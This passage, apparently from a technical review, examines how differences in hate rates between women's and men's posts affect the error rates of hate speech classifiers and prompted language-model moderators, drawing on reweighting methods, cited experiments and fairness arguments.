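The cue can also be imperfect. If wording points to the right gender for 80% of posts and is otherwise unrelated to hate, the hate rate is 24% among posts that read as women's and 36% among those that read as men's. The same doubling of the odds then gives .39 and .53, still on opposite sides of the threshold. A single word can be a strong cue. In *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024), a model estimated a 96% chance that one post's author was male. The estimate fell to 5% when the researchers changed "wife" to "husband".

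The classifier responds to wording, not to gender itself, so when a woman writes like the men in the training data, it starts with the same odds of hate speech for her text as for theirs.

### Weighting posts by label and by gender

Developers often deal with label skew by giving the rarer label more weight in training, so that errors on hateful posts count for more. In the example, 30% of all posts are hateful, so the two labels have equal total weight when each hateful post is weighted 1.67 and each non-hateful post 0.71. This multiplies the starting odds by 2.33 for both genders, so men's odds remain 2.67 times women's. The weighted hate rates are 37% for women and 61% for men, which widens the group label gap from 20 points to 24.

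Balancing the genders alone would do nothing here, because women and men already have equal numbers of posts.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, proposed a weight that depends on both label and group:

weight = P(label) / P(label given group).

The weight is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for women's hateful posts and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for their non-hateful posts. For men's posts, the weights are 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.7/0.6 ≈ 1.17. If each gender has 1,000 posts, women's 200 hateful posts count as 300 and their 800 others as 700. Men's 400 hateful posts and 600 others also count as 300 and 700. Each gender keeps its total weight, so the method removes the label gap between groups but doesn't change any gender imbalance.

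The table compares this with other ways of weighting the same data, including one that gives equal weight to all four combinations of gender and label.

| Weighting | Women, hateful | Women, not hateful | Men, hateful | Men, not hateful | Weighted hate rate, women | Weighted hate rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or by gender alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 40% |
| By label alone | 1.67 | 0.71 | 1.67 | 0.71 | 37% | 61% |
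| P(label)/P(label given gender) | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 30% | 30% |
| All four combinations equal | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 50% | 50% |

With the same assumptions about content as before, and a classifier that learns the weighted rates exactly, the error rates would be:

| Weighting | FPR, women | FPR, men | FNR, women | FNR, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or by gender alone | 5% | 11% | 38% | 21% |
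| By label alone | 10% | 22% | 23% | 11% |
| P(label)/P(label given gender) | 8% | 8% | 28% | 28% |
| All four combinations equal | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Weighting by label alone makes the classifier catch more hate, but it widens the FPR gap from 7 points to 12.

Zhang and colleagues derive their weight by treating the dataset as a biased selection from an ideal one in which label and group are unrelated. On this assumption, women's hateful posts in the example entered the dataset at two thirds of the average rate (0.2/0.3), and giving them a weight of 1.5 corrects for this. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average weighted error on the biased data equals the average error on the ideal data, provided that selection depends only on label and group and doesn't change each group's share of the data.

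Keyword searches can easily break the first requirement. If a search found women's hateful posts with slurs and missed those without, weighting would make the slurs count for more without supplying the missing posts. Large weights are also a problem. If only 2% of women's posts were hateful and the overall rate stayed at 30%, each of those hateful posts would count 15 times, and the classifier could learn their quirks.

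Zhang and colleagues defined the groups in their experiments by identity words in the text, not by author gender. In one of their datasets, 57% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 10% of all comments. To test gender words, they trained a small recurrent network on 12,097 tweets, a quarter of them sexist, and tested it on template sentences in which gender words were equally common under both labels. Weighting reduced FPED from 0.147 to 0.057 and FNED from 0.204 to 0.086, averaged over ten runs. Because the test sentences were balanced in this way, the improvement came from a change in the classifier, not from the measure.

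With weighting, the AUC on the template sentences changed little, from 0.673 to 0.686, but on ordinary test tweets it fell from 0.920 to 0.897. That drop makes sense because gender words were still linked to sexism in those tweets, and the weighted classifier no longer used that link. Swapping gender words in the training tweets, the method of Park and colleagues, reduced the equality differences slightly more than weighting did but gave a lower AUC on the template sentences (0.651). In principle, weighting should also work for author gender, but gender words appear in the text, while an author's gender shows only through indirect cues.

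### Experiments that separate group size from label rates

The Italian and Polish parts of the Multilingual Twitter Corpus have few women and few hateful posts, so results from them can't be used to tell which imbalance matters. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) varied the two separately by inventing the groups. They took more than 500,000 online applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent, and added a column assigning each applicant to group A or B. They trained six kinds of classifier on the first six months of data and tested them on the last two, with a threshold that produced an overall FPR of 5%. They repeated the random assignment ten times for each setting.

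When only the group sizes varied, from an even split to 99% against 1%, the classifiers were fair on average. But when one group was small, results varied widely between datasets, and either group could be treated worse. A group with 1% of the applications would have only about 50 frauds, divided between training and test data, so much of this variation is probably chance error from the small sample.

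When group A's fraud rate was two or four times group B's, group A consistently had a higher FPR and a lower FNR. The gender-cue mechanism predicts the same pattern for men in the example above. Either equalising the fraud rates or hiding the group column was enough to balance the error rates. Hiding the column worked because it was artificial and no other feature revealed the group, whereas in text the wording would still reveal it.

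In another setting, the groups had equal fraud rates, but two extra features made fraud easier to recognise in group B. Both error rates were then higher for group A. Equalising the fraud rates didn't help because they were already equal, and hiding the group column made the FPR gap worse. The directions of the two gaps can therefore suggest their cause. If one group has a higher false positive rate and the other a higher false negative rate, the likely cause is a difference between the groups' label rates in the training data. If both error rates are higher for the same group, that group's cases are probably harder to classify. FPED and FNED don't show which group has the higher error rate.

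Wrong labels had a similar effect to real differences in fraud rates. When Pombal and colleagues relabelled honest applicants in group A as fraudsters until A's apparent fraud rate was twice B's, false positives fell disproportionately on A. Similarly, if annotators too readily label men's harmless posts hateful, a hate speech classifier trained on those labels could produce disproportionately many false positives for men.

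Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning*, ran a comparable experiment on text. Their classifiers predicted whether a tweet had a happy or a sad emoji, and the groups were Black and white authors. They kept the two labels equally common and varied how strongly label and group were associated in training. The test set always had equal label rates in both groups, so changes in the gap came from training. They measured fairness by the average of the gaps in the two error rates, which is half the sum of FPED and FNED when there are two groups. The table converts their training ratios into group label gaps and gives the average error gap in percentage points:

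| Group label gap in training | No correction | Weights by label and group | Fairness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| 20 | 21 | 20 | 8 |
| 40 | 30 | 27 | 7 |
| 60 | 39 | 33 | 7 |

The uncorrected classifier's error gap tripled, while its F1 fell only from .76 to .72. Even with no label gap between the groups in training, its error gap was 13 points, so something else, perhaps dialect differences, also contributed. The weighted version, which also used a training method designed for rare labels, helped only a little. The fairness penalty, which pushes the classifier's average outputs for the groups closer together, kept the error gap nearly constant.

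Weighting by label alone widened the error gap between the groups, as expected. In tests where Black authors wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, and between 70% and 90% of all tweets were happy, the average gap was 38 to 40 points with label weights and 30 to 38 points with no correction. F1 was equal or higher with label weights, so anyone choosing by F1 alone would have preferred the less fair classifier. Weighting by label and group together reduced the gap to between 16 and 25 points.

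Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, used short biographies to compare ways of balancing training data. The classifier predicted which of 28 occupations each person had. They measured the gap between women and men as a type of average of the difference in recall across occupations.

| What the weights balance | Accuracy | Recall gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 16.0 |
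| Total weight of women and men | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Women and men within each occupation | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| All combinations of gender and occupation | 74.7% | 7.4 |

Equalising the totals barely changed anything, because it left the link between gender and occupation in place. Balancing within each occupation gives the same weights as Zhang and colleagues' formula if the two genders are equally common. The fullest balancing had the smallest gap but lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points, partly because it gave rare occupations as much weight as common ones. The loss may well be smaller with only two labels.

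A second experiment in the same paper gave the classifier the author's group as an input. On tweets divided by dialect, with sentiment as the label, the gap was 31 points without this input and 65 points with it, and the input also made the classifier less accurate. After balancing removed the link between group and label in the training data, the gap was 21.5 points without the input and 13.8 with it. In the balanced data, knowing the group seems to have helped the classifier interpret different ways of writing.

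These experiments are strong evidence that differences in label rates between groups in the training data can cause unequal error rates, even when the groups are the same size. However, they concern fraud, sentiment and occupations, and the effect in a particular hate speech dataset depends on how clearly its posts reveal gender.

### Balanced training on hate speech data

Maronikolakis and colleagues inferred gender from the wording of posts, which is an unreliable guide to who wrote them. This matters less for the gender-cue mechanism, because a classifier also has only the wording. It can learn whether posts that read as masculine are hateful more often. The table gives the annotators' labels in the study's three datasets. Davidson and Founta are Twitter datasets named after their lead creators.

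| Dataset | Reads as | Posts | Neutral | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Masculine | 2,716 | 32.2% | 61.9% | 5.9% |
| Davidson | Feminine | 2,338 | 27.7% | 69.5% | 2.8% |
| Founta | Masculine | 26,307 | 81.2% | 12.3% | 6.4% |
| Founta | Feminine | 13,615 | 71.0% | 25.0% | 4.0% |
| HateXplain | Masculine | 4,509 | 43.0% | 23.7% | 33.3% |
| HateXplain | Feminine | 1,103 | 60.7% | 24.6% | 14.8% |

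Masculine posts have the higher hate rate in all three datasets. But many developers merge "offensive" and "hateful" into one positive label, which reverses the gap in Founta and Davidson. In Founta, 29% of feminine posts and 19% of masculine posts would then be positive. In Davidson, the figures would be 72% for feminine posts and 68% for masculine posts. A classifier trained on the merged label could learn to flag feminine wording more readily, while one trained on the hateful label alone could learn the opposite.

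To see whether balancing helps, Maronikolakis and colleagues trained BERT on two samples of the Davidson tweets. One was random. The other had 1,750 tweets of each gender and 3,000 each in African American English and Standard American English. They then compared what the two classifiers predicted:

| | Reads as | Neutral | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels | Masculine | 32.2% | 61.9% | 5.9% |
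| Annotators' labels | Feminine | 27.7% | 69.5% | 2.8% |
| Predictions, random sample | Masculine | 33.8% | 63.2% | 3.0% |
| Predictions, random sample | Feminine | 27.7% | 71.2% | 1.1% |
| Predictions, balanced sample | Masculine | 25.3% | 71.5% | 3.2% |
| Predictions, balanced sample | Feminine | 25.4% | 71.1% | 3.5% |

After balancing the training data, Maronikolakis and colleagues found almost identical predictions for masculine and feminine tweets and concluded that balanced data improved fairness for gender. However, they compared how often the classifier flagged tweets, not how often it was wrong. If the tweets they classified had the same mix of labels as the dataset, the balanced classifier marked about 75% of masculine tweets as offensive or hateful, while annotators had marked 68%. For feminine tweets, it marked 75% and annotators 72%. The classifier trained on the random sample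 was within 2 points of the annotators for both groups. On these figures, the flag rates became equal mainly because the balanced classifier flagged more masculine tweets, and the false positive rate for those tweets must have been at least 21%.

It is also unclear why the predictions changed. The Davidson tweets were already close to gender balance, at 54% masculine to 46% feminine, and Maronikolakis and colleagues sampled to preserve the original label distributions. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' weights, this balancing does not equalise hate rates between genders. It changed the mix of dialects more, since the dataset has more than twice as many tweets in African American English as in Standard American English, and most of the African American English tweets that were assigned a gender were classed as masculine. Chance may also explain the change. If the predictions covered only the tenth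 of the data set aside for testing, the gap of 6 points in neutral predictions before balancing would have a standard error of about 4 points.

Huang tried another approach on four languages of the Multilingual Twitter Corpus, using the genders inferred from photos. It treats each gender as a domain, meaning a body of text with its own habits of language, and adapts a simple method that Hal Daumé III published in 2007 for moving a classifier between domains. The classifier gets three copies of its features, one general, one for women and one for men. During training, a woman's post fills the general and female copies, a man's post fills the general and male copies, and the remaining copy is set to zero. At test time the classifier uses only the general copy, so it doesn't need the author's gender.

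The gender-specific copies are meant to capture patterns that hold for one gender, including a higher or lower hate rate, while the general copy is meant to capture what indicates hate in anyone's posts. The division may not be clean, because the general copy is used for every training post and can still pick up some gender cues.

The table shows the sum of FPED and FNED, in percentage points, before and after adaptation:

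| Classifier | English | Spanish | Italian | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.2 → 4.3 | 27.2 → 18.5 | 21.1 → 17.8 | 12.8 → 11.8 |
| RNN | 5.4 → 4.7 | 25.9 → 22.8 | 30.9 → 25.6 | 44.1 → 11.7 |
| BERT | 4.9 → 2.2 | 15.6 → 10.1 | 12.9 → 12.4 | 19.9 → 9.0 |

All twelve scores fell, although most of the changes outside English are small compared with what chance alone can produce on test sets of this size. The classifiers remained useful as they became fairer. BERT's macro-averaged F1 rose from 66% to 74% in Spanish and from 57% to 67% in Italian, and stayed at 84% in English.

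Huang also tested Zhang and colleagues' instance weights with the RNN. In Spanish, the weights lowered the score from 25.9 to 13.4, but the AUC fell from 70% to 59%, so part of the improvement may only mean that the classifier worked less well. As in the original method, the weights were based on gender words in the text, not the author's recorded gender, so the experiment doesn't show how well weighting by author gender would have worked. Masking gender words also relied on the text rather than the author's gender, and it raised BERT's score from 12.9 to 23.2 in Italian and from 19.9 to 26.4 in Portuguese.

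### Language models that receive only a prompt

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are moving from classifiers trained on labelled posts to language models that are given a moderation policy in their prompt. If a tester applies such a model to a hate speech dataset without fine-tuning it (training it further on the dataset's labels), the hate rates of women and men in that dataset can't affect the model. The skew could still have a small effect if the prompt includes example posts from the dataset, or if the model's original training data included the labelled posts.

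Skew in the test set still distorts the measures just as much. Suppose a model catches 95% of hateful posts and flags 5% of harmless ones for both genders. If 20% of the test posts for women and 40% of those for men are hateful, the model's precision is 83% for women and 93% for men, and it flags 23% of the posts for women and 41% of those for men.

Some moderation models are fine-tuned. Chance and Chang tested several of these, including Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard, alongside general-purpose models. A gap in labels between groups in the fine-tuning data could affect these models just as it affects BERT.

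A general-purpose model may also have learned links between gender and behaviour from the text it was trained on. Hiebert (2026), in *Inferred Author Gender as a Variable Affecting LLM Behaviour*, found that GPT-2, a model from 2019, had learned to estimate an author's gender in some contexts from both style and subject matter. Altering this information inside the model changed its output in ways that sometimes matched gender stereotypes. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that newer models respond differently depending on whether a prompt's wording is typical of women or of men, and that imitation of the user's style doesn't fully explain the difference. Neither result is about hate speech, but together they suggest that a model can detect gender from wording, the first step of the gender-cue mechanism, without training on a skewed hate speech dataset.

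The most direct evidence on author gender and prompted models comes from the emotion study by Smirnov and colleagues, which tested nine language models. The prompt contained only the post and the instruction, yet all nine models made more errors on men's posts, for both positive and negative emotions. If the models had only associated men with negative emotions, they would have made more errors on men's positive posts but fewer on their negative posts. This looks more like the fraud setting in which one group was harder to classify. Smirnov and colleagues treat the language model results as exploratory, and for privacy reasons they ran only models small enough to use locally, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

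Other studies state a person's gender openly and keep the rest of the text the same, which isolates the model's reaction to the stated gender but leaves out differences in how women and men write:

- Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, gave four models 11,270 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. Making the person who described the conflict a woman reduced the odds that a model blamed that person by 9% to 52%. For someone with an even chance of blame, that means a probability of 48% to 32%. Making the other party a woman multiplied the odds of blame by between 2.7 and 9.2.
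- *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) asked six models whether statements were true and varied the gender in the speaker's job title. Between 5.8% and 23.6% of verdicts changed, depending on the model and the pair of versions. Two models called statements false more often when the speaker was male, while GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant preference.

In Sharma and colleagues' study, the gender of the person affected mattered more than the gender of the person being judged. Researchers who record only the author's gender in a moderation test could miss such an effect, or mistake it for an effect of the author's gender if women and men in the dataset attack different people. The direction of the effect may also differ for hate speech. Wang and Song found that two of four models were more lenient towards hateful statements about women, whereas the models in the Reddit study were harsher on conduct that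 affected women.

The evidence on authors outside the two usual gender categories does concern harmful speech. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) found that five language models of the time often flagged gender-queer authors' harmless uses of slurs about their own communities. Stating the author's identity in the prompt helped only a limited amount. A co-author, interviewed in USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024), described earlier work in which tweets by less represented gender groups received higher toxicity scores. That correlation doesn't show that small numbers caused the higher scores. Less represented groups may also use more reclaimed slurs, and Pombal and colleagues found that group size alone produced no consistent bias.

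Changing the prompt may not be enough to correct such errors. Chance and Chang gave models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory slurs, which changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. An instruction to treat women and men alike might have a similarly limited effect, though Chance and Chang did not test one.

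## When a difference in hate rates is a confound and when it is part of the unfairness

Suppose annotators labelled 20% of the women's posts in a dataset hateful and 40% of the men's. This difference can by itself produce gaps in precision and flag rate, so a tester may want to adjust for it before calling a classifier unfair. Whether the tester should adjust for it depends on how the difference arose.

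### One difference, four explanations

In the broad sense, a confound is anything other than the classifier's treatment of a group that produces or hides a measured gap. Causal analysis uses narrower terms. If author gender is the cause of interest and the classifier's decision about a post is the outcome, they are:

- Confounder: something that affects both the gender of a post's likely author and the decision.
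- Mediator: something that author gender affects and that in turn affects the decision.
- Selection effect: a difference between the dataset and the platform that arises because a post's chance of entering the dataset depends on its author, wording or label.
- Measurement error: a difference between a recorded value and the true one, such as a hateful label on a harmless post.

Any of these could produce hate rates of 20% for women and 40% for men. A confounder could do so in a dataset that joins two forums of equal size, where men write 75% of the posts on the first forum and 25% on the second. If 50% of posts on the first forum and 10% on the second are hateful, with no difference between women and men on either, men's overall hate rate is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%, and women's is 20%. The forum is the confounder, and comparing women with men within each forum removes the gap.

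The hate label can't be a confounder in this strict sense, because writing a hateful post doesn't change anyone's gender. Some fairness research uses the word more loosely. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a variable whose distribution differs between groups in a way that explains a gap in performance. The hate label can be a confounder in that sense.

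If men on the platform really write hateful posts twice as often as women, hatefulness is a mediator, meaning that part of gender's effect on flagging passes through what people write. FPR and FNR exclude that part by comparing posts with the same label, while the flag rate includes it.

The way posts are selected could produce the same hate rates even if women and men behave alike. Suppose women and men write equal numbers of posts and 3% of each group's posts are hateful, but the dataset makers' search terms match men's insults better than women's. If they end up with 2,400 harmless posts from each gender, 600 hateful posts by women and 1,600 by men, the hate rates are again 20% and 40%. The rates differ because the search was 2.7 times as likely to find a man's hateful post as a woman's.

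Measurement error does the most damage because it also distorts the error rates. Suppose 20% of each gender's posts are hateful, but annotators also label a quarter of the men's harmless posts hateful. The men's recorded hate rate becomes 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 40%. A classifier that judged every post correctly would appear to miss half of the men's hateful posts and none of the women's. A classifier that copied the annotators' mistakes would score perfectly on every measure while flagging a quarter of the men's harmless posts.

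### Evidence on conduct, collection and annotation

The clearest evidence that men's and women's conduct differs comes from Hilte, Markov and colleagues (2023), in *Who are the haters?*. They studied 10,356 Facebook comments on news posts about migrants or LGBT people, and recorded each commenter's gender and age from the person's profile. Their published counts give the joint table for each language, from which the rates below are calculated:

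| Language | Comments by women | Comments by men | Hate rate, women | Hate rate, men | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 568 | 1,029 | 31% | 43% | 13 |
| Dutch | 1,779 | 2,924 | 45% | 61% | 16 |
| Slovenian | 770 | 1,329 | 40% | 51% | 12 |
| Croatian | 652 | 1,305 | 51% | 61% | 9 |

Men have a higher rate of hateful comments than women in all four languages, though well below double. Age does not explain the gap. In English, men's odds of writing a hateful comment were 1.73 times women's, and 1.85 times after adjustment for age. The adjustment lowered the ratio slightly in the next two languages, from 1.62 to 1.58 in Slovenian and from 1.46 to 1.41 in Croatian. In Dutch, the size of the gap varied with age, and it was not significant among people aged 26 to 35.

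Keyword collection is an unlikely explanation too, because Hilte and colleagues searched for news posts on the two topics, not for comments with particular words. The labels are a bigger worry, because "hate speech" here included swearing at nobody in particular, so some of the gap may reflect how often men swear. Agreement between annotators was also only moderate. The team left out people whose gender or age they could not identify, and they had no account identifiers to correct for repeat commenters, although they found few in the threads they checked by hand. Women and men might also differ less, or in the other direction, on topics other than the two studied.

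Evidence that only counts the people who wrote hateful posts is weaker. Hilte and colleagues cite a study of jihadist tweets in which 95% of the authors were men, but calculating a hate rate for each gender would also require the number of harmless posts by each gender.

In many Twitter datasets, the wording of a post affected whether it was collected. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes how Waseem and Hovy gathered 130,000 tweets containing any of 17 terms and then labelled a sample. Most of the tweets they labelled sexist came from arguments over an Australian television show, and most of the racist ones attacked Muslims. The gender balance among the "sexist" tweets therefore depends partly on who was arguing about that show.

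There is evidence that such searches favour one dialect over others. African American English is over-represented in a 2017 dataset that started from a large public lexicon of hate terms. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to some terms associated with the dialect being more common on Twitter than the rest of the list. A search term that men use more than women could raise men's hate rate in the same way.

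Dialect also provides the best-documented case of annotators misjudging a group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets. Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the labels depended partly on what workers had in mind about the author. The lower figures aren't necessarily correct, since some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

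Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on the 2017 dataset. It wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English associated with white authors. Its accuracy was still higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive and the classifier usually gave them the same label. The 46.3% may be too low, because when annotators wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier flagged it, the result was counted as correct.

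Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed 20,976 invented social media posts to 2,622 people in Germany and the United States. The sender's identity, including gender, had no detectable effect on how hateful a post seemed. Content had a much larger effect, with calls for extreme violence scoring 42 points higher on a 100-point scale than moderate discrimination. In an experiment with 457 participants, Wilhelm and Joeckel (2018), in *Gendered Morality and Backlash Effects in Online Discussions*, found that people judged deviant behaviour online more strictly when it came from a woman. The publisher's summary, *Hate speech from women is judged harsher than that from men* (2018), specifies that this applied to hateful comments against women and sexual minorities.

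Neither experiment suggests that annotators would inflate men's hate rate because they knew a man had written the post. If annotators behaved like the participants in the smaller study, women's recorded hate rate would be too high, and the true gap would be larger than the one in the labels. But annotators often see no name, and the wording can still mislead them. Someone who doesn't know that two men are friends may take their joking insults for hate, much as the workers misread dialect. The emotion study by Smirnov and colleagues, in which annotators misread men's texts more often than women's, makes this plausible, though it did not involve hate speech.

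### Label shift and presentation shift

Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, in which an arrow means that one variable affects another, to work out which performance gaps to expect from different kinds of data. The variables are the group, the label and the text. The researchers assume that unobserved factors, which could include social circumstances, differ between the groups, and they do not treat group membership itself as a direct cause of the text or label.

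The arrow between label and text can point either way. If "hateful" describes an author's intention to attack, the intention comes first and shapes the words. If it means that annotators would call the text hateful, the text comes first. Each direction has two simple forms, and real data can combine them:

| Case | What differs between women and men | What is the same | Equal error rates guaranteed? |
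|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Hate rate | Wording of posts with the same label | Yes |
| Presentation shift | Wording of posts with the same label | Hate rate | No |
| Covariate shift | Mix of texts | Chance that a given text counts as hateful | No |
| Outcome shift | Chance that a given text counts as hateful | Mix of texts | No |

The last column is for a classifier that sees only the text. Under label shift, its error rates are the same for women and men. The FPR for women is the share of their harmless posts that score above the threshold. If women's harmless posts have the same distribution of wording as men's, they also have the same distribution of scores, and so the same FPR. The same argument applies to hateful posts and FNR. It doesn't depend on the hate rates or on how good the classifier is.

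The settings of a simulation by Pfohl and colleagues show how much the type of shift matters. Each case has one numerical feature, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In the label-shift data, half of one group and a tenth of the other are positive, but in both groups the feature averages 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. A rule that flagged every value above zero would have an FPR and an FNR of 16% in each group. In the presentation-shift data, half of each group is positive. One group keeps the same averages, but in the other the feature averages 0 for positives and 1 for negatives. The same rule would have an FPR of 16% in the first group and 84% in the second, despite equal base rates. (The rule is a simple illustration, not one of the models they trained.)

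Pure label shift also rules out the gender-cue mechanism, in which a classifier learns to treat signs of a female author as evidence against hate. The wording has no such cue to learn because posts with the same label look alike whoever wrote them. This no longer holds if the classifier also receives the author's gender, for instance through a name in the prompt.

Posts by women and men don't fit pure label shift. Huang and colleagues found that words such as "yoga" and "bro" helped predict the author's gender in English tweets, and the hate label is unlikely to account for all such differences. These differences change error rates only if they affect the classifier's scores, as "idiot" probably does and "yoga" may not. Sun and colleagues found no significant gender difference in either kind of error on the same English corpus, so for those classifiers the data behaved roughly as label shift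 predicts. In the emotion study, however, prompted language models made more errors on men's posts, which label shift cannot explain.

Covariate shift may better describe the way many datasets were created. If annotators saw only the text and applied the same standard to everyone, gender could affect the label only through the text. Even the best possible classifier could then have different error rates for women and men, because they may write different numbers of borderline posts. Outcome shift fits reclaimed slurs, where the same sentence can be harmless from one author and hateful from another. A real dataset probably contains both kinds of shift.

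### Equal hate rates with unequal error rates

Because wording can differ within each label, equalising the hate rates does not remove every confound. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of harmless posts in plain language and 30% of harmless posts with profanity, whoever wrote them. If 10% of women's harmless posts and 40% of men's contain profanity, then

FPR(women) = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048,

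FPR(men) = 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.132.

Neither line uses the hate rates, so changing them would not affect the 8.4-point gap. Profanity is a mediator here because gender is associated with how people write, and how they write affects the decision. A tester who compared the genders separately on plain posts and on profane posts would find no gap.

Keyword collection can hide this gap. If the dataset makers had searched only for profane posts, the FPR in their dataset would be 30% for both genders, although it would still be 4.8% and 13.2% on the platform. Keyword collection can also create a gap. If women and men swore equally often, but the makers collected men's posts by searching for swear words and women's posts by random sampling, men would have a higher FPR than women in the dataset but not on the platform.

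In their general analysis of selection, Pfohl and colleagues list equal error rates on the full population as guaranteed under label shift only if selection does not depend on the group. A text-only classifier does not need a condition this strict, because randomly discarding half of the women's posts would change the gender balance without changing any true error rate. The danger for a test of error rates is selection that depends on gender and wording together. If selection depends on gender and label together, a test of calibration can mislead, because a score can mean the same for women and men in the dataset but not on the platform. This problem cannot be detected from the dataset alone.

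Davidson and colleagues made a comparison within keywords for dialect. They trained classifiers on five datasets, then applied them to tweets by people who mostly used language associated with Black or with white Americans. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset showed how much the choice of tweets matters:

| Tweets compared | Flagged as hate, Black-aligned | Flagged as hate, white-aligned |
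|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| With a common sexist swear word | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| With a reclaimed form of a racial slur | 57.8% | 64.5% |

Most gaps shrank in such comparisons but did not disappear, and one grew. A classifier trained on the Founta dataset flagged Black-aligned tweets as hate 1.8 times as often overall, but 2.7 times as often among tweets with the swear word. So the two keywords could not account for all the differences. Because nobody had labelled these tweets, the rates show how often the classifiers flagged tweets, not how often they were wrong. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that real differences in content could explain some of the remaining gaps.

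### Are unequal false positive rates unfair?

Sap and colleagues treat the higher false positive rate for African American English as a sign of discrimination. The philosopher Robert Long disputes this kind of inference in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). He argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, and that fairness depends on whether a procedure weighs the risk of error properly for each person.

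If wrongly removing a harmless post is four times as bad as leaving a hateful one up, and correct decisions do no harm, a moderator should remove a post only when the chance that it is hateful exceeds 4/(4 + 1) = 80%. Sam Corbett-Davies and co-authors, whom Long cites, discuss the same kind of rule. Different thresholds for women and men would be justified if mistakes harmed one group more, but a difference in hate rates would not justify them by itself.

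A grading example supports the argument. One section of a course has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the other has 10 and 20. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section and 20 in the second, and 80% of the Bs in each are correct, so 2 are wrong in the first and 4 in the second. The teacher therefore gives a B to 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in the first section (10%) and to 4 of the 10 in the second (40%). A student in the second section who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake but, according to Long, has no reason to wish to be in the first section, because the teacher grades the same way there.

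The argument then runs as follows:

1. Belonging to the group with the higher FPR gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group.
2. If an inequality gives nobody such a reason, nobody can base a complaint of procedural unfairness on it.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair.
4. Unequal false positive rates are therefore not enough to make a procedure unfair.

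The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which holds better for some classifiers than for others. The earlier classifier had 80% precision and recall for both genders, with an FPR of 5% for women and 13% for men. Its flags are equally reliable for both genders, as a B was in both sections, so the argument applies.

The profanity-sensitive classifier has almost the same gap in false positive rates, 4.8% for women and 13.2% for men, but the argument does not justify it. Suppose this classifier also catches 80% of hateful posts by each gender, and both hate rates are 20%. Its precision is then 81% for women and 60% for men. A flag on a man's post is wrong 40% of the time, about twice as often as a flag on a woman's post. Men therefore have a reason to object even by the standard Long defends, that the same score should carry the same risk in both groups.

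This happens because profanity is weaker evidence of hate in posts by men. In this example, 80% of each gender's hateful posts are profane. Among 1,000 posts by women, 160 hateful posts and 80 harmless ones contain profanity, so 67% of the profane posts are hateful. Among 1,000 posts by men, 160 hateful posts and 320 harmless ones contain profanity, so only 33% are hateful. A classifier that treats profanity the same way for both genders therefore overestimates the risk that a man's profane post is hateful. Testers can't distinguish this classifier from the one with equally reliable flags by the FPR gap alone, so they also have to look at precision and hate rates.

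Long also argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. If they were, there would always be some reason of fairness to raise the threshold for the group with the higher base rate or lower it for the other, and sometimes there is none. Suppose a government gave money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equalising the false positive rates would mean a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid. In moderation, equalising the rates would mean leaving up a man's post while removing a woman's post that was equally likely to be hateful.

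This second argument assumes that changing thresholds is the only way to equalise the rates. That may be true for a fixed, calibrated score, but developers can also build a better classifier. A classifier that could distinguish friendly swearing from abuse would lower men's FPR without treating equally risky posts differently. Long accepts that people can complain if a procedure exposes them to more error than necessary, so by Long's standard they can also object to a gap that better training could remove.

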